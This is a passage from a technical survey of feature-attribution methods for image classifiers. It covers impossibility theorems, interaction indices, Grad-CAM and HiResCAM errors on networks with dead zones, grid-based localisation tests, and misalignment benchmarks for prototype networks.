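Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove a different kind of limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems apply to every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of functions equal the sums of its scores for each function. In a model that adds up functions of single features, each feature's score then depends only on its own function. The class of models must also be moderately rich, and neural networks easily meet this condition. Roughly, the class must contain functions that behave in one chosen way near the image and in another chosen way farther away, where the baseline lies.

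A user sees only the scores and has to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the image, such as whether a slight increase in a feature would raise the output. The idea of the proof is to build two models that have the same scores but opposite answers. One feature is enough to show how. Let x be the brightness of a patch, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 1 in the image, and compare

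A(x) = x, B(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, so both scores must be 1 by completeness. But at x = 1, A has a slope of 1, while B is past its peak and has a slope of −1. With several features, we can use linearity to repeat this construction for each one separately.

Now take any rule for turning scores into answers, and suppose it answers "yes" with probability p when it sees a score of 1. It is then right about A with probability p and right about B with probability 1 − p. Define sensitivity as the lowest chance of a correct answer among all models for which "yes" is right, and specificity as the lowest chance among those for which "no" is right. For every rule based on the scores,

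sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Guessing "yes" at random with probability p, without using the map, reaches exactly 1. In this sense, the scores are no better than random guessing. This comparison is about the accuracy a user can guarantee over a whole class of models, and does not mean that users of these maps are right half the time on trained networks. Someone who knows more about the model, for example that it has no peak like the one in B, can do better. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to describing a model's local behaviour, detecting its reliance on spurious features, and algorithmic recourse, which means finding a change to the input that would change a decision.

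The construction needs no interactions, so it shows a different limit from AND and OR. In both A and B, the score of 1 correctly gives the effect of resetting the patch to the baseline. It fails to measure the effect of small changes because completeness makes it account for the whole distance from the baseline. A plain gradient, which is not complete, correctly measures the effect of small changes, giving 1 for A and −1 for B.

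*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one can stand in for another, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and place every feature in order. A computer has checked a version of the proof. The theorem matters for claims about which regions a task requires, because two equally accurate classifiers may rely on different regions. It does not rule out a map that is faithful to one particular network.

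### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a model by defining them precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can outperform complex attribution methods. Occlusion is one way to do this. With two regions, four runs describe AND or OR completely. For a 7×7 grid, measuring the effect of covering each region alone takes 50 runs, one on the original image and 49 with one region covered. Testing every pair takes another 1,176 runs.

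Answering a question about a range of changes requires sampling. Suppose the user asks whether any small change in brightness can alter the predicted class, and 5% of the allowed changes do so. The chance that n random trials all miss these changes is 0.95^n, so 59 trials give a more than 95% chance of finding one. If only one change in a million alters the class, reaching the same chance takes about three million trials.

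Answers obtained this way apply only to the images tested unless the user also knows something about how smooth the model is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves a version of this for counterfactual explanations, which show a changed input that receives a different decision. If the model can be any continuous function and nothing guarantees stability around the original or the changed input, such an explanation is not informative about the model's behaviour elsewhere. The proof relies on the fact that a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points, so the outputs already seen do not constrain its outputs for other inputs.

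Direct querying also requires the user to know what to ask. An engineer who does not yet suspect that a classifier relies on a watermark, or on a hospital label in the corner of a scan, may use an attribution map to decide what to test.

### Scores for pairs of regions

A different response is to keep the explanation general but give it more numbers. For two regions i and j and a set S of other visible regions, the interaction is

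f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)

When S is empty, this difference is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. A positive value means the regions complement each other, and a negative value means they can replace each other. An interaction index averages these differences over many sets S and may also cover groups of three or more regions.

The four Shapley axioms determine a unique score for each single region but not for interactions between regions, and each interaction index resolves this ambiguity differently. The Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single regions but gives up completeness. Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley-Taylor index restores completeness by assigning all interaction effects above the chosen order to the largest groups it reports. Tsai and colleagues' Faith-Shap uses weighted least squares to find the scores that best predict the logit over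 all sets of visible regions.

The differences appear with three patches and a logit of x1·x2·x3, if the explanation may use only single patches and pairs.

| Index | Each single patch | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

When two of the three patches are visible, the true logit is 0, but the scores for those patches and their pair add up to ⅓ with Shapley-Taylor and ⅙ with Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap gets closer by giving negative scores to patches that never lower the logit. No index limited to pairs can represent this function exactly, just as no map of single scores can represent AND.

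More recent work extends integrated gradients in the same direction. In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) build on it to develop a general theory of scores for groups of features, which they test on a few examples. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) separates the joint terms, then divides each one among its features according to which enables the interaction earlier on the way from the baseline, instead of splitting it equally. As its steps become finer, its scores approach those of integrated gradients. The separate joint terms are the more useful part, because the final score for each feature still doesn't show the interaction.

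### The cost of more scores

The number of possible scores grows quickly with the number of regions.

| Regions | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (4×4) | 120 | 560 | 65,536 |
| 49 (7×7) | 1,176 | 18,424 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 196 (14×14) | 19,110 | 1,235,780 | 1.0 × 10⁵⁹ |

Even a single exact Shapley value or pairwise index requires the logit for every subset. At 1,000 runs per second, evaluating every subset of the 49 regions in a ResNet-50 grid would take about 18,000 years. The problem is worse with individual pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for a 100×100-pixel image, evaluating a single random order of the pixels takes 10,000 runs, compared with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for integrated gradients. Samek and colleagues consider exact interaction values infeasible for most deep networks. Practical tools estimate them from a sample of subsets, as *SHAP-IQ*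 (2023) does for indices of any order.

Some explanations remain hard to compute even when only small groups of features interact. Refaeli, Elboher and Katz (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study networks that add up functions of small groups of features. They look for a minimal set of features that provably guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. This problem is Σ₂ᴾ-hard even when the group size is capped at a fixed number, which places it above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Under standard complexity assumptions, every exact algorithm then needs exponential time in the worst case. For more restricted networks, Refaeli and colleagues give algorithms that keep much of the efficiency of models without interactions.

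### Scores for groups of regions

A few well-chosen groups of regions can replace the 19,110 pair scores if they capture most of the evidence. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical argument for using such groups and a method for finding them.

Their measure of failure, the insertion error, compares the logit change from showing only a subset of the features with the sum of the scores in that subset. For AND with scores α1 and α2, the total error over all subsets is

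|α1| + |α2| + |1 − α1 − α2| ≥ 1

The inequality holds for any scores. The Shapley values (½, ½) reach the minimum error of 1, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 0). Giving the group {1, 2} a single score of 1 removes the error. For OR, removing the error takes three groups: each patch alone, with a score of 1, and the pair, with a score of −1.

You et al. extend the lower bound to sums of two overlapping products, with the d features in three equal sets and the middle set in both products. They find that the minimum total error grows exponentially with d, but the number of subsets grows faster, so the average error per subset shrinks. Giving every feature a score of zero produces a total error of 2^(1+d/3) over 2^d subsets. For nine features, that is 16 over 512 subsets, or about 0.03 on average. However, the errors all fall on subsets that contain at least two thirds of the features, which are the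 inputs most like a complete image. You et al. also prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups to remove the error entirely, which guarantees a short explanation only if m is small.

The method, Sum-of-Parts, turns an existing classifier into one that predicts from groups:

1. An attention module looks at the whole image and proposes up to 20 groups, each with 20% of the patches.
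2. The original classifier, with its weights frozen, runs once on each group with all other patches masked.
3. A second attention module gives each group a weight c_i, setting many weights to zero.
4. The final logit is the sum Σ_i c_i·y_i, where y_i is the classifier's logit for group i.

The sum is exact, as in CAM, but here the classifier receives only the visible patches when it computes y_i. Groups may overlap and need not be contiguous, so one group can contain two distant parts of an object.

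On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, the original vision transformer had an error of 9.7%, Sum-of-Parts had 26.7%, and FRESH, an earlier method that predicts from one selected group, had 53.7%. Performance stopped improving at about five groups, and using two groups instead of five raised the error by 6 percentage points. The full version runs the classifier 20 times per image. Archipelago, which tests pairs of features for interactions, needs a number of runs that grows with the square of the number of features.

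The loss of accuracy means that Sum-of-Parts explains a new classifier, which often disagrees with the original. The choice of groups may be another weakness, because the first module processes the whole image and could encode the answer in the shape of a group. The classifier's logits would then not be the real source of the prediction. You et al. tested this by training a network to predict the class from the masks alone. It reached 0.10% accuracy, no better than chance, compared with 13.40% on masks from one competing method. This makes a hidden code unlikely, but it does not explain why the module chose those patches. A group's score also does not show how the patches inside it interact, and each group has about 39 patches on a 14×14 grid.

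### How strong the interactions are

None of these theorems measures how much a trained classifier relies on interactions. Take the logit

f(x) = x1 + x2 + c·x1·x2

at (1, 1), with a blank baseline. If c = 0.01, each patch has a Shapley value of 1.005 and covering it lowers the logit by 1.01, so one number per patch is perfectly adequate. If c = 10, the Shapley value is 6, covering the patch lowers the logit by 11, and showing it alone adds only 1. The two functions are equally non-additive in the eyes of a theorem that only assumes an interaction exists.

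*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that accurate models of different types can persistently disagree about feature importance if the true relationship contains at least one interaction. It acknowledges that it does not bound this effect by the strength of the interactions. It also measures how common interactions are in 24 datasets, but those datasets are tables, so the measurements don't carry over to image classifiers.

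The size of interactions between patches also cannot be inferred from a network's architecture, so it has to be measured in classifiers like VGG and ResNet. Dhamdhere and colleagues expect strong interactions in deep networks because these networks are good at combining pixels into larger patterns. Samek and colleagues note that many deep networks are locally linear, which suits maps with one score per pixel. But local linearity only rules out interactions between changes small enough to stay within one linear piece. The function max(x1, x2) is linear on each side of the line x1 = x2, yet completely covering its two patches still gives an interaction of −1.

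## Tests on networks that cannot use part of the image

No one knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary classifier, so a method's output cannot be checked against it. Some researchers therefore build networks in which certain pixels provably cannot affect the logit. The correct score for those pixels is zero, so a map that highlights them is wrong, however plausible it looks. Most of these tests target Grad-CAM and related methods, whose errors come largely from one step in the formula.

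### One coefficient per channel

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced CAM's fixed channel weights with averaged gradients. Let A_kc be the activation of channel c in cell k, K the number of cells and z the logit of the class. Then

α_c = (1/K) Σ_k ∂z/∂A_kc

L_k = ReLU(Σ_c α_c A_kc)

The first line averages the gradient over all cells to give one coefficient per channel. The second sums the channels in each cell, weighted by these coefficients, and sets negative totals to zero so that the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. In one of their examples, the result closely resembled an occlusion map but took orders of magnitude less computation.

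With average pooling and a linear head, the gradient of the logit with respect to a channel is the same in every cell. Averaging that gradient over cells therefore loses no information, and Grad-CAM returns the CAM with its negative values set to zero. VGG-16 has no average pooling, and its first dense layer has a separate weight for each channel in each cell, so the same activation can raise the logit in one cell and have no effect in another.

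Suppose a network has one channel and two cells, with activations (2, 3), and its head computes the logit z = 1·A_1 + 0·A_2. The logit is 2, and all of it comes from the first cell. Grad-CAM averages the gradients (1, 0) to get a channel weight of ½, so its map is (1, 1.5). The second cell gets the higher score even though it has no effect on the logit. Averaging can also hide a negative contribution. If the head's weights are (3, −1), the average is 1 and both cells get positive scores, although the second lowers the logit.

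*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) objects to averaging the gradient for another reason. In its example, three channels respond to different parts of an object and are active in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells. If the gradient is 1 wherever a channel is active, the coefficients are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts appear only faintly in the map. Grad-CAM++ reweights the positive gradients so that all three channels count equally, but it still multiplies each whole channel by one number. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes gradient-based methods as the reference point for most CAM research and notes that the averaged gradient can miss localised evidence.

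### A theorem about untrained networks

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove that Grad-CAM makes this kind of error in a simple network before any training. The network applies V filters to a greyscale image, followed by ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. Pooling shrinks the feature map from h×w to h′×w′ cells, and the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled map are zero. The filter values and the remaining weights are independent random draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If h′ is even and V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score of cell (i, j) satisfies

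E[L_ij] ≥ [(V − 20)/√V] · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖

Here ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch that the filters read at that cell. The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it is the same in both halves of the image. A bright patch in the lower half therefore has a positive expected score, even though only a narrow strip of that half, at the boundary, can affect the logit.

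The expectation is positive because of the final ReLU. Each coefficient α_c is an average of random weights and is as likely to be negative as positive, so the total for a cell is symmetric around zero before the ReLU. A given cell in the lower half therefore scores zero in about half of these random networks and above zero in the rest. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM fails to separate used from unused cells in an untrained network, which is less worrying than the same failure in a trained one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues name the restriction to untrained networks as their main limitation. They justify the analysis by citing work in which networks stay close to their initial weights throughout training, but this holds only under certain conditions.

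### A dead zone in a trained network

To test whether the error survives training, they removed VGG-16's last pooling layer, which left a final feature map of 14×14 cells, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first dense layer. After training on ImageNet, this network reached 87.0% top-5 and 66.5% top-1 accuracy, compared with 90.4% and 71.5% for the same network without the mask. They suggest that the loss was small because the object is usually in the centre of ImageNet photographs.

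The nine rows make up 64% of the feature map, but the region of the image that cannot affect the logit, which they call the dead zone, covers only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image. The fifth row of cells is the lowest that the head can use, and it is centred about 72 pixels from the top. Without the last pooling layer, each cell has a receptive field 196 pixels wide, so the fifth row depends on pixels down to row 170.

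They needed images with something tempting in the dead zone, so they built two datasets of 100 images, with one image for each of 100 animal classes:

- STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class.
- STACK-GEN consists of generated pictures of one animal on top of another of the same kind, cropped so that the lower animal is mostly in the dead zone.

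For each enlarged map Λ they computed

μ = ‖Λ in the dead zone‖ / ‖Λ‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A correct map has μ = 0.

| Method | What multiplies each channel | μ on STACK-MIX | μ on STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8% | 22.8% |
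| Score-CAM | Score of the image when masked with that channel | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in the logit without that channel | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Opti-CAM | Weights optimised to raise the masked image's score | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | First principal component of the activations | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for every cell | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages are ratios of norms, not shares of the total score. A flat map would have a μ of √0.24, or about 49%, so Grad-CAM puts much less into the dead zone than a map with no information would. Grad-CAM's results varied widely between images, with a spread of 13.4 percentage points on STACK-MIX. EigenCAM did slightly worse than a flat map. It never uses the head, so the zeroed weights play no part in its calculation.

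The results for Ablation-CAM suggest that gradients are not the underlying cause of the problem. Ablation-CAM tests a channel's effect directly, by setting the channel to zero and measuring how much the logit falls, but it then applies the result to every cell in the channel, including cells with no connection to the head. Grad-CAM++ may do worse than Grad-CAM because it is designed to highlight every occurrence of an object equally, and the network here can use only one of the two occurrences.

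This failure occurs only when the head weights a channel differently in different cells. A ResNet's standard head gives each channel the same weight in every cell, so Grad-CAM at the last layer cannot fail this way. Its map there is as exact over cells, and as uncertain over pixels, as CAM's.

### HiResCAM and the pixels it leaves out

HiResCAM avoids the dead zone by skipping the average. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own gradient and then add up the channels:

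L_k = Σ_c (∂z/∂A_kc) · A_kc

This correctly gives (2, 0) in the two-cell example. If the network ends in a single dense layer with weights w_kc and bias b, the logit is z = b + Σ_k Σ_c w_kc A_kc. The gradient ∂z/∂A_kc is then w_kc, so L_k is exactly the amount that cell k adds to the logit. This extends the CAM identity to heads whose weights differ between cells. Draelos and Carin therefore state that HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only locations the network used.

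They give no such guarantee for networks with several dense layers, and the masked VGG has three. HiResCAM scores 0% on it because the first dense layer has zero weights for the bottom nine rows, which makes the gradient zero in those rows whatever the later layers do.

Draelos and Carin also compared the two methods on photographs from PASCAL VOC, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling. They report a distance of exactly 0 between HiResCAM's maps and the true contributions, but this follows from the proof, not from the experiment. In 250 pairs of maps, crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM also matched the objects' outlines slightly better in the ResNet, with an average overlap of 31.8% compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. The less faithful method thus looked more convincing and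 did better on a localisation test. In chest scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had diagnosed lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

The guarantee applies only to the map's cells, but Draelos and Carin enlarge the map to the size of the image. They consider this acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. The masked VGG tests that assumption well because its receptive fields determine exactly which pixels can affect the logit.

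HiResCAM assigns zero to the bottom nine rows of cells. After bilinear enlargement, the map is zero from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image, whereas the dead zone begins at row 171. The 82 rows in between, 37% of the image, can affect the logit through the upper cells even though the map is zero there. Rows near the bottom of this band probably have little influence, because they are at the edge of the receptive fields. But row 89 is only about 17 pixels from the centre of the fifth row of cells, or about half a standard deviation of the effective field that Kim, Koo and colleagues measured for VGG-16.

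Grad-CAM highlights pixels that the network cannot use. HiResCAM fixes this error by correcting the coefficients, but it still leaves out pixels that the network can use, because it places each feature-map cell's score over the pixels beneath that cell.

### The grid pointing game and DiFull

A second group of tests arranges several photographs in a grid. In the grid pointing game, each photograph belongs to a different class, and a map for one of these classes should highlight only the photograph that contains it. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the right place:

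score = Σ_{p in the target photograph} A⁺(p) / Σ_{all p} A⁺(p)

A⁺(p) is the attribution of pixel p, with negative values set to zero. For a 2×2 grid, a flat map scores 0.25 and a perfect map scores 1.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that this game can penalize a faithful map. The network processes the grid as one image, so a photograph of one dog breed can raise the logit for another breed elsewhere in the grid. They confirm this by occlusion in one example. A map that correctly highlights both dogs loses points.

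Their alternative, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification head, so no pixel in one photograph can affect the logit of another's head. An extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), explains that this is a stricter form of removal than covering the pixels, because a network can still respond to the shape and position of a covered patch.

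DiFull also tests whether a method merely finds features of the class. The photographs at the top left and bottom right belong to the same class, so such a method will highlight both. Grad-CAM does this because it averages the gradient of the top-left logit over the entire grid and applies the average everywhere, even though the gradient is zero in the other three quarters. If both photographs activate the class's channels equally, and the other two don't activate them at all, Grad-CAM scores 0.5. Layer-CAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each cell, passes the test. Unlike the masked VGG, DiFull exposes this error even in ResNets, because it makes their pooling cover only one photograph at a time.

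DiPart is a less artificial version of DiFull. It keeps the separate heads but processes the grid as one image, so a cell near a border can depend on the neighbouring photograph, and attribution outside the target is no longer provably wrong. Results on DiPart and DiFull were very similar, even though ResNet-152, one of the networks in the extended study, has a theoretical receptive field more than three times as wide as the 448-pixel grid. In the examples from VGG networks, gradient-based maps gave scores to only a narrow band beyond the border. This suggests that a cell's gradient mostly stays within a moderate distance, which agrees with the measurements of effective receptive fields. Both findings rely on gradients, so they have the same limits.

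### Comparing methods at the same layer

The usual comparison between methods is unfair, according to Rao and colleagues, because each method starts from a different layer. They divide the network into two parts:

f(x) = f_explain(f_pre(x))

Grad-CAM normally takes the last feature map as given and explains only f_explain, which in a ResNet is pooling and one linear layer. Integrated gradients normally starts from the pixels and has to explain the whole network. Late features are also more specific to a class, whereas early ones respond to edges in all four photographs. A late-layer method also does not have to trace any information that the convolutional layers in f_pre moved between positions.

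The researchers ran every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence and generated 2,000 maps per method for each test. The first study covered VGG11 and ResNet-18, and the second extended the comparison to seven networks, with similar results.

| Method | Grid game, at the input | Grid game, at the last layer | DiFull |
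|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Close to chance | High, similar to Grad-CAM | Near-perfect at all layers |
| Input×gradient | Close to chance | High, similar to Grad-CAM | Near-perfect at all layers |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | High | High | Near-perfect at all layers |
| Grad-CAM | Median below chance | High | Worse than in the grid game |
| Occlusion | Good for about half the grids | Considerably better | Near-perfect at the input, slightly lower later |
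| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Input×gradient multiplies each value by its gradient, so at the last layer it is the same as HiResCAM. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighting each by the resulting score. It does badly because a pixel outside the target gets credit whenever a mask leaves it visible along with pixels inside the target.

Grad-CAM's advantage over integrated gradients disappears at the last layer. Grad-CAM does worse than a flat map when applied at the input. Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that their method separates classes much less well in shallower layers.

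Noise is part of the problem at the input. Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel-level maps from integrated gradients with a Gaussian that had a standard deviation of about 32 pixels, then compared each map's localisation score with that of Grad-CAM at the last layer for the same grid. The blur raised the rank correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG11, from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet-18, and from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152. After blurring, the two methods did well and badly on many of the same grids. With a wider blur, integrated gradients at the input outperformed Grad-CAM at the last layer on the VGG networks, despite explaining the full network.

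The same blur helped input×gradient on VGG networks but not on ResNets. Rao and colleagues blame batch normalisation, which centres activations on zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, the blur did not help there either.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has the best scores overall, but they may be misleading. LRP starts with the logit and passes it back layer by layer, using a fixed rule to divide each unit's share among its inputs. In the convolutional layers, the version in the table passes relevance only along positive contributions. Other versions use a parameter γ to control how much extra weight positive contributions get. When Rao and colleagues set γ to 0.01 or less, localisation at the input was poor. Their explanation is that the positive-only rule carries the signs from the last layer back to the pixels.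 The map then localises well because the last layer does, even though the negative contributions from the layers in between are missing.

They also changed a network so that LRP would fail DiFull, without changing any of the network's outputs. They inserted a layer with two extra units that collect the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The next layer adds the two together, so they cancel. The positive-only rule passes attribution back through only one of them, so nearly all the attribution moves to photographs that cannot affect the logit. LRP's near-perfect score therefore depends on how the network is written, and not only on the function it computes.

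Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, ranked attribution methods differently using a stricter version of the grid game. They added random noise to the image many times and counted only pixels that consistently ranked among the highest. Across 12 methods and five networks, LRP and RISE had the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. RISE did poorly in both studies by Rao and colleagues, and evidently does better when the test also measures stability.

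### Data with known parts

Tests with masked networks or grids don't measure how a map divides credit within the usable region. Synthetic data can be used to test this. With FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-rendered cartoon birds, researchers can render the same bird without its beak or tail and compare the change in the logit with the map's score for that part. This avoids putting a grey square in the image, but the effect of removing one part still depends on which other parts are visible, so the AND and OR problem remains.

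In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) test saliency methods on datasets whose labels follow logical rules. No method they analysed captured all the information needed for classification in every scenario. They warn that evaluations based on masking can be biased, because most methods cannot fully ignore an input.

Researchers know the rule that produced the labels in these datasets, but a trained network may have learned a different one. For instance, if either of two parts is enough to identify a class, the network can reach perfect accuracy while relying on only one. A map that gives the other part no credit would then be faithful to the network, even though it doesn't match the labeling rule.

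### Errors that these tests miss

An attribution map is definitely wrong if it highlights a dead zone or a disconnected photograph, but avoiding them is only weak evidence that the map is faithful. Rao and colleagues describe a high score on DiFull as necessary but not sufficient. A map that gave every pixel in the target photograph the same score would get a perfect result, even if the network had relied entirely on a watermark in one corner. DiFull also measures position only to the nearest quarter of the grid, so a map could misplace the evidence by 100 pixels within a photograph without affecting the result.

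Some methods pass these tests almost automatically because they multiply by the gradient, which is zero wherever the network has no connection to the image. In an ordinary classifier with a global receptive field, every pixel can affect the logit at least slightly, so the question is how much each one does, which tests that zero out weights don't measure.

On networks not built for such tests, researchers usually measure localisation instead, and the choice of measure can determine which method scores best. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared methods on eight ordinary networks and found that Grad-CAM's apparent lead came largely from scoring maps against bounding boxes. With exact object outlines, VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight. A low localisation score also does not show whether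 the method or the network is responsible. *How to Probe* (2025) uses the grid pointing game to compare differently trained networks instead of different methods, so a difference in score can reflect a change in either the network or the method.

These tests can miss the error that global receptive fields make possible. An example is the earlier network, in which each of two cells carries the content of the other's patch, with a third patch added whose cell has a weight of zero. With patch contents of (1, 3, 5), the logit is 1 + 3 = 4, and CAM with a separate weight for each cell, or HiResCAM, gives the map (3, 1, 0). The third patch correctly scores zero and the scores add up to the logit, but the first two scores are still swapped.

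## Experiments that change pixels outside the highlighted region

Changing pixels outside the highlighted region can expose the swap that tests with dead zones and grids miss. In the three-patch network, the map gives patch 1 a score of 3, but blanking patch 2 lowers that score to 0 even though patch 1 is unchanged. The same experiment works on any trained network, without zeroing weights or knowing the correct map. We keep the highlighted region fixed, change the rest of the image and check whether the region's score changes. If it does, the region's pixels did not determine the score alone. An unchanged score does not prove that they did, because a different change to the rest of the image might have altered it.

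### Prototype networks

Prototype networks suit this experiment because they tie each part of an explanation to one small region. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known example, ProtoPNet. Its convolutional layers turn a 224×224 image into 7×7 feature cells. The network also stores ten learned vectors, called prototypes, for each class, and compares the vector z of every cell with every prototype p:

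s(z, p) = log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against one for a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. For each prototype, max pooling keeps only the score of the best-matching cell, and a linear layer combines these scores into logits.

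During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class. The software can then show a crop of the new photograph next to a crop of the training image it supposedly resembles. To find each crop, it enlarges the 7×7 map of similarity scores to the size of the image and draws the smallest box that contains the top 5% of values.

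ProtoPNet's explanation is exact at the level of cells, because the similarity scores are part of the network's own calculation. Enlarging the similarity map to pixels relies on the same unproven step as CAM, and ProtoPNet takes that step twice, once for each crop. Chen and colleagues justify the enlargement by noting that the map preserves the spatial arrangement of the convolutional output, but that arrangement is also one of cells, so it does not justify the step to pixels.

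### Optimised changes outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, define the spatial misalignment of a prototype as

Δ = max ‖S(x) − S(x̄)‖

where S(x) is the prototype's similarity map for the image x, and x̄ is any image that matches x inside the highlighted region. This definition is very strict. Even if every cell depended only on its own patch, Δ would be above zero, because changing a distant patch would change the score of that patch's own cell. No one can search all possible images either, so their benchmark uses a more practical test:

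1. Find the prototype with the highest score in the image, and draw a box around the top 10% of values in its enlarged map.
2. Compute the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels outside the box in the direction that lowers it.
3. Repeat this for 40 steps, with a maximum change of 0.01 per step and 0.4 in total.
4. Run the network on the new image and compare the results.

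The box covers at least a tenth of the image, the area of a square about 71 pixels wide. This makes the test fairly lenient, since the area beneath a single cell is only 32×32 pixels.

Three measures compare the two runs. Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Activation change is the relative drop in the prototype's score. Rank change is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher than the chosen one. The prototype's score is a maximum over cells, so another cell can become the maximum when the original one weakens. Activation change may therefore understate the effect on the original cell.

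### Results for four networks

Sacha and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and three successors on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. TesNet uses a different similarity function, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. All four used the convolutional layers of ResNet-34, whose final cells have a theoretical receptive field 899 pixels wide by the recursion given earlier. The corrected versions are the best that Sacha and colleagues obtained by retraining the networks to reduce misalignment. Each value is an average over three training runs.

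| Network | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, changed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, corrected | 8.5% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, corrected | 9.0% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
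| ProtoPool, corrected | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1 | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, corrected | 20.7% | 1.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% | 78.0% |

ProtoPNet's top score fell by almost a quarter on average, even though no pixel inside the box had changed. The boxes moved less than the percentages might suggest. For two boxes of equal size, a location change of 24% is a sideways shift of about 14% of their width. A user could therefore see nearly the same crop before and after a large drop in the score.

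TesNet appears far more robust than ProtoPNet, but part of the difference comes from how each network measures similarity. When Sacha and colleagues trained TesNet without its special loss terms, its results barely changed, so they attribute its robustness to its similarity function. ProtoPNet computes similarity with a logarithm that is very steep at small distances. If the squared distance between a cell and a prototype grows from 0.02 to 0.04, the score falls by 17%. For unit vectors, the same change lowers cosine similarity, the kind of measure TesNet uses, by 1%, from 0.99 to 0.98. Activation change is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two networks. Accuracy has the same units for both, and the gap in accuracy loss is much smaller, with TesNet losing 5.8 percentage points and ProtoPNet 8.2.

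### Retraining to reduce misalignment

The correction has two parts. The first is an alignment loss, which requires a second pass through the network for each training image. The first pass produces the similarity maps as usual. The training code then picks a random prototype of the correct class, blanks everything outside the top 10% of its enlarged map, and runs the network again. The loss is the distance between the prototype's two maps,

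L_align = ‖S(x) − S(x_masked)‖

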